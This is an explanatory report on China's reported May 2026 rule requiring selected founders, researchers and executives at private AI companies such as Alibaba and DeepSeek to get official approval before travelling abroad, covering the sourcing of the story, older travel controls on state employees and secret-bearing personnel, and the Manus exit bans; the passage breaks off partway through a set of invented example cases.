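# Who falls under China's May 2026 travel approval rule for AI staff

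## What was reported in May 2026, and how firm is the evidence?

China reportedly requires certain founders, executives and researchers at the country's private AI companies to get official permission before each trip abroad. The Chinese government has published no such rule, and no text of it has surfaced. The news agency Bloomberg first reported the requirement on 26 May 2026, and most later coverage is based on that story. Bloomberg named Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples of the companies affected. Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that also builds the Qwen AI models, and DeepSeek is a start-up that became known worldwide in early 2025 for its openly released models.

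China has for years restricted travel by some groups, including nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned firms. Bloomberg described extending these restrictions to employees of private companies as unusual.

### What Bloomberg reported

ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026) carries Bloomberg's report in full. Bloomberg reported that government agencies have begun to restrict people who do advanced AI work and whom they consider strategically important to the country. These people need approval from the "relevant authorities" before they travel overseas. The authorities have already notified some of them, whom Bloomberg's sources described as a mix of start-up founders, researchers and executives. A listed person is someone the authorities have told that the requirement applies to them. The sources also said that people are listed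 for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer.

Bloomberg said it was unclear how broadly the curbs would apply across the industry, what level of seniority they might target and which roles the authorities could add. It did not name any of the listed people or say how many there were.

The May report gave no start date either, only that agencies "have begun". Later summaries differ on the date. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a follow-up that Bloomberg published on 28 September, dates the restrictions to the beginning of 2026. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same follow-up, says only that they applied "earlier this year". The looser wording is safer because nothing in the May report supports a January start.

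### Reporting, approval and exit bans

Much of the confusion about the rule comes from running together three degrees of control, all of which appear in Bloomberg's story.

Travel reporting is the lightest requirement. A person tells the authorities about a planned trip but does not have to wait for permission. Some private-sector AI engineers had been required to report trips "for some time" before May 2026, according to Bloomberg's sources. The sources said approval had not "necessarily" been required as well, so some engineers may have needed permission before then too.

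Under a travel approval requirement, people can't travel unless the authorities agree, whereas a reporting duty only requires them to give notice. If a listed founder asks to speak at a conference in Singapore and gets no answer, the founder can't go, so the authorities can stop the trip without giving a reason or even making a decision.

An exit ban is a formal decision that a person may not leave China. Border officers enforce it, and it applies to every trip until the authorities lift it. The example in Bloomberg's story is Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore. The American company Meta bought it for $2 billion. Citing the Financial Times, Bloomberg reported that while the authorities investigated the acquisition, they barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China. Bloomberg gave no legal basis for the bar, but it had the same effect as an exit ban.

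In 2025, Chinese authorities told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States but did not ban such trips outright, according to the Wall Street Journal. That advice concerned only one country, whereas the approval requirement, as Bloomberg described it, covers overseas travel in general.

If officials refused every request from a listed person, the approval requirement would amount to a ban, and that person would be no freer to travel than the Manus co-founders. Bloomberg reported neither refusals nor approvals in May, so it is unclear how strictly officials apply the requirement.

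### Who stands behind the claims

Everything new in the May story comes from people Bloomberg described as "familiar with the matter", who asked for anonymity because the issue is sensitive. The rest is background, some of it from other newspapers.

| Claim in Bloomberg's May story | Basis Bloomberg gave |
| --- | --- |
| Some people in advanced AI work need approval before travelling abroad | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
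| The authorities have told some founders, researchers and executives so | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The authorities list people by their importance to the country | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| Some private-sector engineers already had to report trips | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
| The plan is not necessarily linked to the Manus affair | Unnamed people familiar with the matter |
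| The authorities barred two Manus co-founders from leaving | Financial Times |
| The authorities told top AI figures to avoid the United States | Wall Street Journal |
| State-owned firms hold senior executives' passports | General knowledge, with no source named |

Bloomberg did not say how many sources it had or whether they were officials, company staff or people on the list. A founder on the list knows what an official told them, and so do the colleagues who rearrange the founder's trips, but few people outside government would know first-hand how the authorities drew up the list. The claim that some people have received such notices is therefore probably firmer than the claim about how the authorities choose them, even though Bloomberg attributes both in the same way.

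Bloomberg faxed a request for comment to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees industrial policy for the technology sector, and got no response. Representatives of DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond either. Not much follows from their silence, because a company with staff on such a list has good reason to keep quiet, and the industry ministry does not control the borders. The police and immigration authorities do, and Bloomberg mentioned no request to them.

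*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026), a brief Reuters dispatch from the same day, attributed the whole account to Bloomberg and added that Reuters "couldn't immediately verify the report". This is a standard caution and casts no particular doubt on Bloomberg's sources, but Reuters, which has its own reporters in China, had nothing of its own to add that day.

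### Copies and independent reporting

The evidence for the rule is narrower than the number of articles about it suggests. Some articles share the same text. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), stamped 8:12 UTC on 26 May, opens with the same paragraphs as ThePrint's version, which ThePrint labels as auto-generated from Bloomberg's news service. Others are rewrites. At Fortune, Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, retold the story with a "reportedly" and noted that the parameters were unclear. The German technology site heise online did much the same in *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent*. Neither article adds a new source for the requirement. Four months later, Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, still credited the approval requirement to Bloomberg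 alone.

The one apparent exception is MLex, a news service that covers regulation for lawyers and companies. On 3 June, eight days after Bloomberg's report, MLex's *China tightens exit controls on top AI talent amid US tech rivalry* (2026) attributed the news to what "MLex has learned", the usual wording for a newsroom's own reporting, and did not credit Bloomberg in its opening. It listed founders, elite researchers, top engineers and senior executives at companies including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Unlike Bloomberg, it also named a government body, the Exit-Entry Administration under the Ministry of Public Security, as the issuer of the measures.

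The MLex report adds some support, but less than a full second confirmation. In the publicly available opening, MLex cites no document and describes no source, not even as a person familiar with the matter, and it qualifies the passage on who is covered with the words "are understood to be". Bloomberg had already named the same two companies. MLex may have spoken to different people, or to some of the same ones. The agency it names is the best sign of separate reporting, because a reporter could not have got that name from Bloomberg's May text.

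Identifying the agency would also help show whether the rule is a single national measure or a set of instructions from several bodies, each to people in its own field. Bloomberg referred to "government agencies" and unspecified "relevant authorities", which fits either possibility. MLex reported that one administration "issued" the measures, which suggests a single measure. So far, it is the only account to suggest this, and nobody has produced the measure itself.

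Bloomberg reported on 28 September that China had extended the curbs to some family members. According to 黃's summary, several people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that government departments had recently been explaining the wider restrictions to those affected. In InternetUA's extracts, two of the sources said that agencies had already told several specialists that their relatives' trips needed clearance. The follow-up shows that Bloomberg stood by its May account and had people willing to talk about later developments. But it came from the same newsroom and perhaps the same sources, so it does not independently confirm the original claim.

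### Official silence

No Chinese ministry or agency is known to have publicly confirmed or denied the May story. Foreign correspondents often ask about stories of this kind at the foreign ministry's regular press conferences. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 27, 2026*, the ministry's transcript from the day after Bloomberg's story, contains no questions about AI staff. The ministry's transcripts for 28 and 29 May don't mention the subject either.

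A week later, on 5 June, the state broadcaster CCTV asked about Western commentary on an AI race between China and the United States. According to the ministry's transcript, Mao Ning answered that AI is a new frontier for all humanity and that contest and rivalry should not dominate it. The exchange was about cooperation between countries and did not mention travel restrictions.

The ministry publishes these transcripts itself, so someone may have asked the question even though it doesn't appear in them. The lack of a denial is also not an admission, because the ministry had nothing to deny if no one put the question on the record.

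The authorities have probably told at least some people at private AI firms to get approval before going abroad. Bloomberg's account is specific, Bloomberg built on it four months later, and MLex appears to have reached a similar account independently. The other details are much less certain. The May story cites no source, not even an anonymous one, for the number of people, the date of the first notices or the legal form. Only anonymous sources support the reported basis for selection.

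### Misreadings in the press

Several outlets overstated Bloomberg's story, most often by applying the rule to everyone in the field. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* opens by saying that China "now requires people working in AI at private firms" to secure approval before leaving. Bloomberg wrote of selected individuals, and ThePrint's version of the story says "some AI professionals" directly under the headline. Tom's Hardware also describes a list and notes that there is no guidance on which roles it includes, which makes little sense if the requirement covers the whole workforce. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says the affected group is growing to "several thousand researchers", a figure that does not appear in Bloomberg's May text.

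Other outlets described the approval requirement as a ban. Tom's Hardware called it a "travel ban". In Slovenia, the magazine Monitor headlined its 30 September article *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* ("The greatest artificial intelligence experts may not travel abroad"), though the article explains that they need permission to do so. The Next Web called the policy an exit ban in practice, "applied informally and without judicial review". That may turn out to be a fair judgement of how the system works, but it did not come from Bloomberg, which in May described only the Manus co-founders as barred from leaving. By 黃's account, Bloomberg's September story said that the measures do not amount to a complete ban on travel by the people under restriction or their families.

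The error about passports has probably caused the most confusion. The Next Web said Bloomberg had reported that top engineers and researchers at private firms were being asked to surrender their passports to their employers. Bloomberg's May story mentions passports only once, to say that state-owned enterprises hold those of senior executives and Communist Party officials. The claim about private staff comes from elsewhere. Prior credits Bloomberg for the approval requirement, and The Information, a technology news site, for the news that DeepSeek had asked some employees for their passports. The Next Web's dates are also inconsistent. It places the DeepSeek episode "earlier this year", meaning 2026, but also at about the same time as the Wall Street Journal's report on travel to the United States, which Bloomberg dates to 2025.

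An employer that keeps an employee's passport can stop a trip without any official taking part. Under the approval requirement, the authorities decide, and a listed person could have a passport at home and still need their permission to use it. Some people may well face both restrictions, and Bloomberg's story doesn't rule that out, but it is evidence only for the approval requirement.

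## Who in China already needed permission to travel abroad?

China's older travel restrictions cover prominent university researchers as well as nuclear scientists and state-firm executives, according to *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, another copy of Bloomberg's May story.

Bloomberg did not name the rules behind these controls, but published documents describe two systems that fit. The first covers registered personnel, who are state employees whose employers file their names with the exit-entry police. When these employees apply for a travel document, the police ask for the employer's consent. The second covers secret-bearing personnel, whose posts give them access to state secrets. China's secrecy law requires them to get approval before going abroad. A professor or state-firm executive would normally come under the first system, and a nuclear weapons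 scientist under both.

### Registered personnel

Everyone in China once needed their employer's consent to travel abroad privately. The implementing rules of the old exit and entry law, which ministries issued in 1986 and revised in 1994, required residents to submit their employer's opinion. State employees still need consent. Shanghai University of Electric Power's rules on private travel (2019) trace this requirement to a 2003 national circular, the Interim Provisions on private travel abroad by state employees.

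Zhejiang Normal University issued rules on private travel by staff on 27 April 2026, a month before Bloomberg's story. The university registers mid-level managers, staff at or above the rank of associate professor or its equivalent, members of government talent programmes, recipients of special state allowances and people in secret-bearing posts. It can also add anyone else it thinks necessary. The personnel office sends the names to the exit-entry department of the local police and updates the list when people join or leave it.

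A registered professor who wants a passport applies to the university first. If the university agrees, the personnel office writes a letter of consent, which the professor takes to the police. Once the passport is ready, the professor has ten days to hand it in. The Party's organisation department at the university keeps the managers' passports, and the personnel office keeps everyone else's.

The professor needs another approval to get the passport back, and the university approves only one trip at a time. For most registered staff, the discipline inspection and personnel offices review the request, and the personnel office decides. Grounds for refusal include an open disciplinary investigation, a pending resignation, or a judgment by the relevant departments that the person is unsuitable to travel. The university must also approve any later change to the dates or destination. After the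 trip, the professor returns the passport and uploads a screenshot of their official border-crossing record so the university can compare the actual trip with the approved one.

The police check much less than the employer does. The National Immigration Administration (NIA), under the Ministry of Public Security, issues travel documents and runs border checks. As of June 2025, according to the NIA's guide to Hong Kong and Macau permits, soldiers and registered state employees had to apply in person and submit a letter of consent from their employer or its superior body. The NIA opened an online renewal service in 20 cities in May 2024, but registered employees can't use it because applicants can't upload supporting documents.

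The guide covers only Hong Kong and Macau, but Zhejiang Normal University describes the same kind of letter for passports. In the letter, the employer consents to the issue of a passport, which can then be used for many trips. Holding the passports of registered staff gives the employer practical control over later trips, which it would not have if staff kept them at home. The central authorities have long pushed for this control. Zhejiang University of Finance and Economics's rules on passport custody cite a 2015 national campaign by the Party's Organisation Department and the Ministry of Public Security against officials who obtained or held private travel documents in breach of the rules.

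How often people may travel depends on the employer. The rules on private travel (2019) of the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping, a state research institute, normally allow registered staff one private trip a year and other staff two. Staff can make up to three if, for example, a close relative works or studies abroad on a state posting. The institute also registers the heads of companies it controls, which is one way a company executive can come under the registration system.

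The Party's rules on reporting personal matters also require officials at deputy county level and above to declare their passports and private trips. The same requirement applies to leaders and middle managers of centrally owned companies. These rules cover only reporting, and any approval to travel comes from a separate procedure.

These rules cover private trips. The foreign ministry's description of official travel sets out a separate channel for official trips, in which one authority approves the purpose of the trip, another reviews the traveller, and the employer or its superior body keeps the official passport. Universities try to stop staff, including AI researchers, from avoiding this channel by presenting official trips as private ones. Guangzhou University's notice on private travel (2024), for example, in principle bars staff from applying for private travel to attend academic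 conferences as members of the university.

### Secret-bearing personnel

The second system is based on the State Secrets Law, whose current version took effect on 1 May 2024. A Japanese translation by the trade agency JETRO, updated in March 2026, still lists that revision as the latest. The law's implementing regulations, State Council Order 786, have applied since 1 September 2024.

Article 43 of the law divides secret-bearing personnel into core, important and general, according to how far their work involves secrets, but doesn't define the grades further. Under Article 50 of the regulations, each organisation decides which posts are secret-bearing and vets candidates before they start. The police and the state security authorities help with the vetting if the organisation asks. A person's grade can determine whether they may travel at all. At the surveying academy, core personnel generally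 can't get permission for private trips, while people in the lower two grades can apply.

Article 45 of the law requires secret-bearing personnel to get approval from the "relevant departments" before leaving China. Under Article 52 of the regulations, the organisation's personnel department and secrecy office each give an opinion, and then the decision goes to whoever has authority over the person's appointment or over foreign travel. Travellers must also attend secrecy training before they leave, and they must report on their time abroad. At the surveying academy, the discipline inspection office and the applicant's own department also have a say, and the academy leader responsible for secrecy makes the final decision.

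Article 45 forbids officials to approve a trip if the relevant authority believes that it would endanger national security or cause major loss to national interests. This makes refusal easy to justify, because officials need only expect such harm and don't have to show that the traveller has broken a rule or intends to. Neither the law nor the regulations sets a deadline for the decision or an appeal procedure, though Article 55 of the regulations provides for compensation, under other state rules, for people whose lawful interests suffer because of their secrecy duties.

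The limits continue after the person leaves the post. Article 46 of the law imposes a declassification period, during which former secret-bearing personnel may not take jobs or go abroad in breach of the rules. Under Article 53 of the regulations, the organisation they are leaving sets the length of this period, and neither text gives a minimum or maximum. If someone leaves the post without permission, or seriously breaks the rules during the period, the former employer must report it to the secrecy authorities. The law sets no end date for the duty to keep the secrets.

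### How a private company's staff can enter

Few people at a private AI company would be registered personnel, since the system is for state employees. The most likely exception is someone who also has a state job, such as a professor in Zhejiang who founded an AI start-up but kept the university post. The professor would remain on the university's list and would need its consent for private trips, including those for the start-up, but only while holding the post.

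The secrecy system is more open to private companies. Article 41 of the State Secrets Law applies to "enterprises" that do classified work, whoever owns them. Under Article 47 of the regulations, the company need not be state-owned, but it must have existed in China for at least a year, have no criminal record and no leak in the past year, use Chinese nationals for the classified work, and have suitable premises, skills and secrecy procedures.

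Article 48 of the regulations requires companies to get a secrecy qualification from the authorities if they integrate classified information systems, develop or produce weapons, build classified military facilities or handle the physical media on which secrets are stored. For other classified work, Article 49 requires the state body that places the contract to check the company's ability to keep secrets and to sign a secrecy agreement with it.

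If a ministry hired a private AI company to adapt a language model to classified files, the engineers who worked with the files would hold secret-bearing posts and need approval to go abroad. An equally talented colleague who trained the company's public models would not need it, unless that job also involved secrets. An engineer could also still be restricted because of a previous job, for example after leaving a weapons institute for a start-up before the declassification period ended.

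Some people on the list Bloomberg described may do classified work, but Bloomberg did not report that any do. Neither older system selects people by their importance to the country, which is the reported basis for the AI list. Both would exclude a leading researcher at a private company who has no state job, no access to secrets and no declassification period to complete. If Bloomberg's account of the selection is right, the new list covers people whom the older systems could not.

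### Wider controls on state employees since 2024

The older controls have also spread, mostly down to ordinary staff. Radio Free Asia's *China slaps travel restrictions on teachers, banking sector staff* (2024) quoted a bank employee in Guangdong who said that everyone in the banking system now had to apply at least ten working days before leaving the country. She said some cities allowed one trip a year and others two. Radio Free Asia is funded by the US government, and these figures come from one person who gave only a surname. They may not hold for banks elsewhere.

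The evidence on schools is better. In October 2024 the Financial Times reported on a drive to collect passports, drawing on interviews with more than a dozen public-sector workers and notices from education bureaus in half a dozen cities. Firstpost's *Why China is asking school teachers to hand in their passports* repeats the account of a primary school teacher in Sichuan, who said that all teachers and public-sector employees had been told to hand in their passports and had to apply to the city education bureau if they wanted to travel. IBTimes UK's *China Demands Teachers Surrender Passports* says the drive also covered Hubei and Anhui, and that it extended the 2003 rules from middle- and high-ranking officials to rank-and-file staff of schools, universities and other state institutions.

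Some retired people lost their passports too. A 76-year-old told the Financial Times that, more than ten years after he retired from a state-owned aircraft maker, the company took back his passport for "security reasons" and barred him from visiting family abroad. China's foreign ministry told the newspaper that it was not aware of the situation.

Universities have also tightened their procedures for ordinary staff. Guangzhou University's 2024 notice requires all staff to apply before any private trip, at least five days ahead if they travel during the holidays. It also in principle rules out tourism and family visits on working days. At Zhejiang Normal University, unregistered staff may keep their passports, but their department has to approve each trip.

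Zhejiang Wanli University's rules on registered personnel (2026), dated 18 June, cover managers, all staff from associate professor level up, members of talent programmes and people in secret-bearing posts. Hangzhou Normal University's rules on private travel (2016) covered nearly the same groups, so the 2026 rules do not appear to be a response to the contest over AI talent, and not every new university rule is a sign of further widening. In Zhejiang, at least, universities were registering senior academics long before anyone reported restrictions on private AI companies. The evidence of change since 2024 is firmer for junior employees, though no official count of them is known.

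### An employer's permission and a restriction at the border

Someone who travels without their employer's permission has broken a rule, but border officers won't necessarily stop them. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, discuss this in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, written for clients about new exit and entry rules that came into force in September 2026. In their reading, failing to get an organisation's approval, or failing to return a passport to its custody, is generally an internal matter. A restriction takes effect at the border only when an authority with the legal power to impose it has formally done so and notified the immigration authorities.

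If a registered professor keeps a passport that should be in the personnel office's safe and flies to Tokyo without asking, border officers have no restriction to enforce, according to Song and Guan. The university can punish the professor afterwards. Zhejiang Normal University's penalties range from a warning talk to Party or administrative discipline, with referral to the judicial authorities if the person has committed a crime. Border officers would still stop a professor whom another authority has lawfully barred from leaving, even if the university had approved the trip.

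Song and Guan's distinction is a law firm's reading, not an official ruling, but it fits the published procedures. However, the employer's consent also matters outside the organisation when a registered person applies for a travel document. Without the employer's letter of consent, the application is incomplete, and the police can delay it even if no one has imposed an exit ban.

Secret-bearing personnel are a harder case because a national law, not just an employer's rules, requires them to get approval. Yet the State Secrets Law doesn't specify how border officers would learn that a traveller needed approval or lacked it. Article 57 lists twelve kinds of punishable conduct, such as illegally copying secrets or mailing them abroad. Unapproved travel isn't one of them and would have to fall under the general clause that follows the list. Song and Guan's test suggests that here, too, border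 officers would need a formal decision before they could turn someone back.

In practice, an employer that holds its employees' passports rarely needs border officers to stop them from leaving the country. This also applies to private companies such as DeepSeek, which reportedly asked some employees for their passports.

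## How did travel controls reach private AI companies?

DeepSeek's demand for passports dates from early 2025, more than a year before Bloomberg's story about the approval requirement. Around the same time, officials were advising leading AI founders and researchers to stay away from the United States. The table lists the reported controls in their likely order. Its dates are when the press reported the controls, which may be older.

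| Date of report | People covered | Who restricted them | What it meant for them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026, as an existing duty | Some engineers at private AI companies | Unspecified authorities | They had to report trips abroad |
| February 2025 | Leading AI founders and researchers | Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang | They were to avoid the United States |
| March 2025 | Some research and development staff at DeepSeek | Company executives, perhaps on official instructions | They could not travel abroad freely |
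| March 2026 | Two co-founders of Manus | Chinese authorities investigating a takeover | They could not leave China |
| May 2026 | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms | Unspecified government agencies | They needed permission before each trip abroad |

### Reporting trips and avoiding the United States

Of these controls, the duty to report trips has the least certain start date. Bloomberg's sources said only that it had existed "for some time". They did not name the agency that received the reports or mention a penalty for failing to file one. Advance notice gave officials a chance to talk an engineer out of a trip.

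On 28 February 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, according to The Standard's summary of the story, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*. Those who went anyway had a similar duty to report their plans first and brief the authorities when they got back. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that the authorities wanted detailed reports on the people the travellers had met.

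If Bloomberg's sources meant this duty, it was at least 15 months old by May 2026. But the two accounts don't match exactly, because Bloomberg's sources were talking about engineers and overseas trips in general, while the Journal's were talking about more prominent people and mainly one destination.

According to the Journal, officials gave this advice because they feared that AI experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the United States might have an executive detained and use the case in negotiations with China. They were thinking of Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, whom Canada arrested in 2018 at Washington's request. The fear of detention explains why the advice singled out the United States, though researchers could reveal confidential information in any country.

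The advice may have covered countries besides the United States. The Asia Business Daily says in its summary that the advice covered Western countries, including the United States, while The Standard mentions only the United States.

The advice was not formally binding. GZERO Media (2025) described it as warnings from officials in the technology hubs of Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, without an official travel ban. But a company that depends on the goodwill of local officials can't easily ignore such warnings, and the Journal reported that one founder had canceled a US trip after instructions from Beijing.

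### Travel limits and passports at DeepSeek

Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu first reported the DeepSeek restrictions in The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*. Citing three people familiar with the company, they wrote that its executives had "in recent weeks" barred some of the staff who develop its AI models from traveling abroad freely.

DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was also holding the passports of key staff so that they could not leave the country without approval, according to NDTV's summary of The Information's report. The Verge's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports* quotes a passage that says the aim was to protect "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets".

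The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the travel restrictions came from DeepSeek's management or from the government. The Information reported that the company's executives imposed them. Two other sources told The Information that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders. Given that involvement, the province could well have asked DeepSeek to restrict its engineers' travel, but the published accounts don't show that it did.

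It is not known how many people the restrictions affected. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, according to The Decoder, and The Information reported restrictions only for some of the research and development staff. Firstpost's headline, *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025), is therefore too broad.

Firstpost discussed the restrictions in an article on 17 March 2025, so The Information's report can't be from December 2025 or from 2026. "In recent weeks" places the start of the restrictions in about February or early March 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January. The Next Web also placed the start shortly after R1's release, but dated it to 2026.

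The DeepSeek restrictions were much stricter for the affected employees than the advice on US travel. They applied to every foreign destination, and engineers whose passports High-Flyer held could not simply ignore them. But as far as the reports show, the employer still decided who could travel. The reports do not indicate that employees would have needed separate official approval if the company had returned their passports.

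### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports for its users. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus in March 2025. DW reported that the company ran Manus on Western AI models rather than building its own.

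In July 2025 Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff in China, and re-incorporated its parent company in Singapore. According to DW, the move helped Manus avoid American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on how start-ups could transfer intellectual property and capital abroad.

On 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus. It did not disclose the price, which the Wall Street Journal put at more than $2 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Meta said Manus would have no remaining Chinese owners and would end its operations in China. According to Fortune (2026), the Chinese authorities soon said they would review the deal and pointed out that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

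The commerce ministry opened a formal investigation in January 2026. According to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, the ministry reviewed the deal under export control law. Meta was acquiring a team and its know-how along with a software system, and it was unsettled whether such a transfer counts as exporting technology. If it does, the movement of engineers is a matter for export regulators as well as the police.

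In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned two of Manus's founders to Beijing. Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, both lived in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) credits this account to the Financial Times.

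The evidence is slightly stronger for the summons than for the exit bans. The Financial Times had three sources for the meeting and two for the bans, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*. The bans were to last while the regulators reviewed the deal. Xiao and Ji could still travel inside China, and Manus was seeking lawyers and consultants to help resolve the matter, according to The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*. Meta said the purchase had complied with the law.

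On 27 April the NDRC's office for the security review of foreign investment prohibited Meta's takeover of Manus and required the parties to withdraw. The one-line statement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny pointed out that the order referred to the acquisition of the Manus "project" rather than any particular legal entity. The firm read this wording as letting the regulators look past the Singapore registration to the Chinese business behind it.

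The order did not end the exit bans. Quartz (2026) reported on 12 June, while the deal was being unwound, that Xiao and Ji still could not travel abroad. On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and delete some user data generated since the day of the purchase, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that by 3 September the company was operating under its original founders. It is unclear whether Xiao and Ji can now leave China.

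### Did the Manus case lead to the May requirement?

Officials barred Xiao and Ji from leaving because of an investigation into a particular transaction. Fortune reported in 2026 that China routinely does this to people who may face an investigation, whatever their industry. Listed researchers need approval to travel even if they are not under investigation. Bloomberg reported no end date for that requirement, whereas the bans on Xiao and Ji were tied to a review that would eventually finish.

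CISTEC (2026), a Japanese information centre on trade controls, notes that Order 841, the exit and entry rules in force since September, provides a clear legal basis for exit bans on national security grounds. The authorities stopped the Manus founders from leaving in March, about six months before those rules took effect.

Bloomberg's sources said in May that the plan to restrict AI staff was not necessarily linked to Manus. The timing supports them, at least on the policy's origins. The Journal reported officials' fears about leaks in February 2025, before Manus launched its product and ten months before Meta bought the company. The DeepSeek restrictions also came well before the sale.

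Still, the takeover most likely added urgency to a policy already under way, although no source has said that officials drew up the list because of it. Bloomberg reported in a September follow-up, as quoted by InternetUA, that Chinese officials became more worried about losing key technology and talent after Meta bought Manus. heise online also presented the May restrictions as following the dispute. They did come later, but the timing doesn't show that the dispute caused them.

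### What was new in May 2026

The government's approval requirement was new in targeting AI talent and employees of private companies, as heise online reported, but earlier travel controls had already affected such people. The February 2025 advice concerned AI founders, and DeepSeek, a private company, had restricted its own engineers' travel.

People who previously only had to report their trips now need permission to travel. The authorities no longer have to persuade them that a trip is unwise, as they did with founders planning to visit the United States.

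Officials also tightened control over foreign investment. The Next Web reported in May that in late April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies had told leading AI firms, including Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance, to turn down American capital in coming funding rounds unless they had prior clearance. Bloomberg described these limits as part of the fallout from Manus. Private companies and their staff now needed state approval for travel and investment that they had previously arranged themselves.

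The employer's role also changed. The state can control its own employees' travel through organisations it already runs, but Alibaba and DeepSeek are private. Before May 2026, the known ways to keep their staff in the country were official advice, exit bans in individual cases, secrecy rules for those who handled state secrets, or the company's own cooperation, as at DeepSeek. Under the requirement Bloomberg described, the authorities can refuse a trip even if the employer approves it. By September, they had reportedly extended the requirement to some relatives of staff, whose travel an AI company has no authority over.

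## Who is on the lists, and how are people chosen?

The listed people are founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies whom Chinese officials have judged critically important to the country. No report names any of them. For most people in the industry, readers can only guess from the reporting whether the requirement applies, though some guesses are much better supported than others.

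### How officials reportedly choose people

According to Bloomberg's May story, officials decide whom to list by judging each person's "critical importance to the country", and not "just" by looking at rank or employer.

The word "just" means that officials can still consider rank and employer. A chief scientist usually knows more about a company's plans than a new recruit does, and someone at DeepSeek is more likely to work on leading models than someone at a firm that sells chatbots to hotels. But on the most natural reading, a senior post or a famous employer isn't enough to put someone on the list, and people can be listed even if they are junior or work for an obscure company.

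Bloomberg wrote that the authorities are "also" adding people in this way. The word "also" probably introduces a second contrast with state-owned companies. Bloomberg had just described how these companies hold their senior executives' passports, and had called it unusual for the government to restrict travel by private-sector staff. Choosing people individually would then be the other unusual feature. A looser but less likely reading is that the authorities list some people for their posts alone and others for their individual importance.

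Bloomberg said that the restrictions apply to people who are "involved in advanced AI work" and whom the authorities also consider strategically important. Neither criterion has a known official definition. "Advanced AI work" could mean only training the most capable models, or it could also include building the computing clusters and preparing the data.

"Importance" is just as vague. It could refer to what a person knows or to what China would lose if that person left for good. The two usually coincide, but not for a researcher who helped train a leading model and then quit to write novels. She no longer contributes to Chinese AI, but for a year or two she could still tell a foreign competitor how her old team trained the model. Officials worried mainly about leaks would want her on the list, while those worried about losing productive engineers would have little reason to include her.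 Both worries appear in the reporting. The advice against US travel in 2025 reflected a fear of leaks, and the backlash over Manus was about the loss of both technology and talent.

On either meaning, a researcher with no plans to emigrate and a perfect record of keeping secrets could be listed because of the quality of their work, so being listed does not imply that officials suspect someone of anything. Good behaviour would not obviously get a person removed. No report describes anyone leaving the list, or any rule for removing people who change jobs or retire.

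Officials might want to choose people one by one because a list organised by post, like the ones that universities send to the police, would miss many of China's best AI staff. Bloomberg wrote that much of the country's best AI talent emerged after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly at large technology companies or private startups. Many of these people may be too new to the field to hold senior posts, and few would hold state jobs.

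Still, Bloomberg did not rule out a role for rank, saying it was unclear what level of seniority the authorities might target. If officials judged each person entirely on their own merits, they would not be targeting any particular level. They may use job levels or roles to decide whom to assess, since they cannot assess every engineer in China. That fits everything Bloomberg reported, but no source has described the procedure.

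MLex's June description also mixes rank with ability, since the "elite researchers" and "top engineers" it mentions don't necessarily manage anyone. Bloomberg's sources did not mention engineers among the people who had already received notices. The difference may not mean much, because the same person often does both research and engineering at AI companies.

### Five invented cases

None of the following people exists, but their situations are common enough in the industry to show how far the reported criterion reaches.

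Suppose the founder of a small startup runs a company of twelve people in Chengdu that adapts openly released models for law firms. The authorities have notified some startup founders, which makes it more plausible that she is listed, but being a founder is not enough by itself. Her company doesn't train leading models, and officials might not count its work as advanced AI. Accounts of Bloomberg's September follow-up also describe the affected founders as well known, which she is not.

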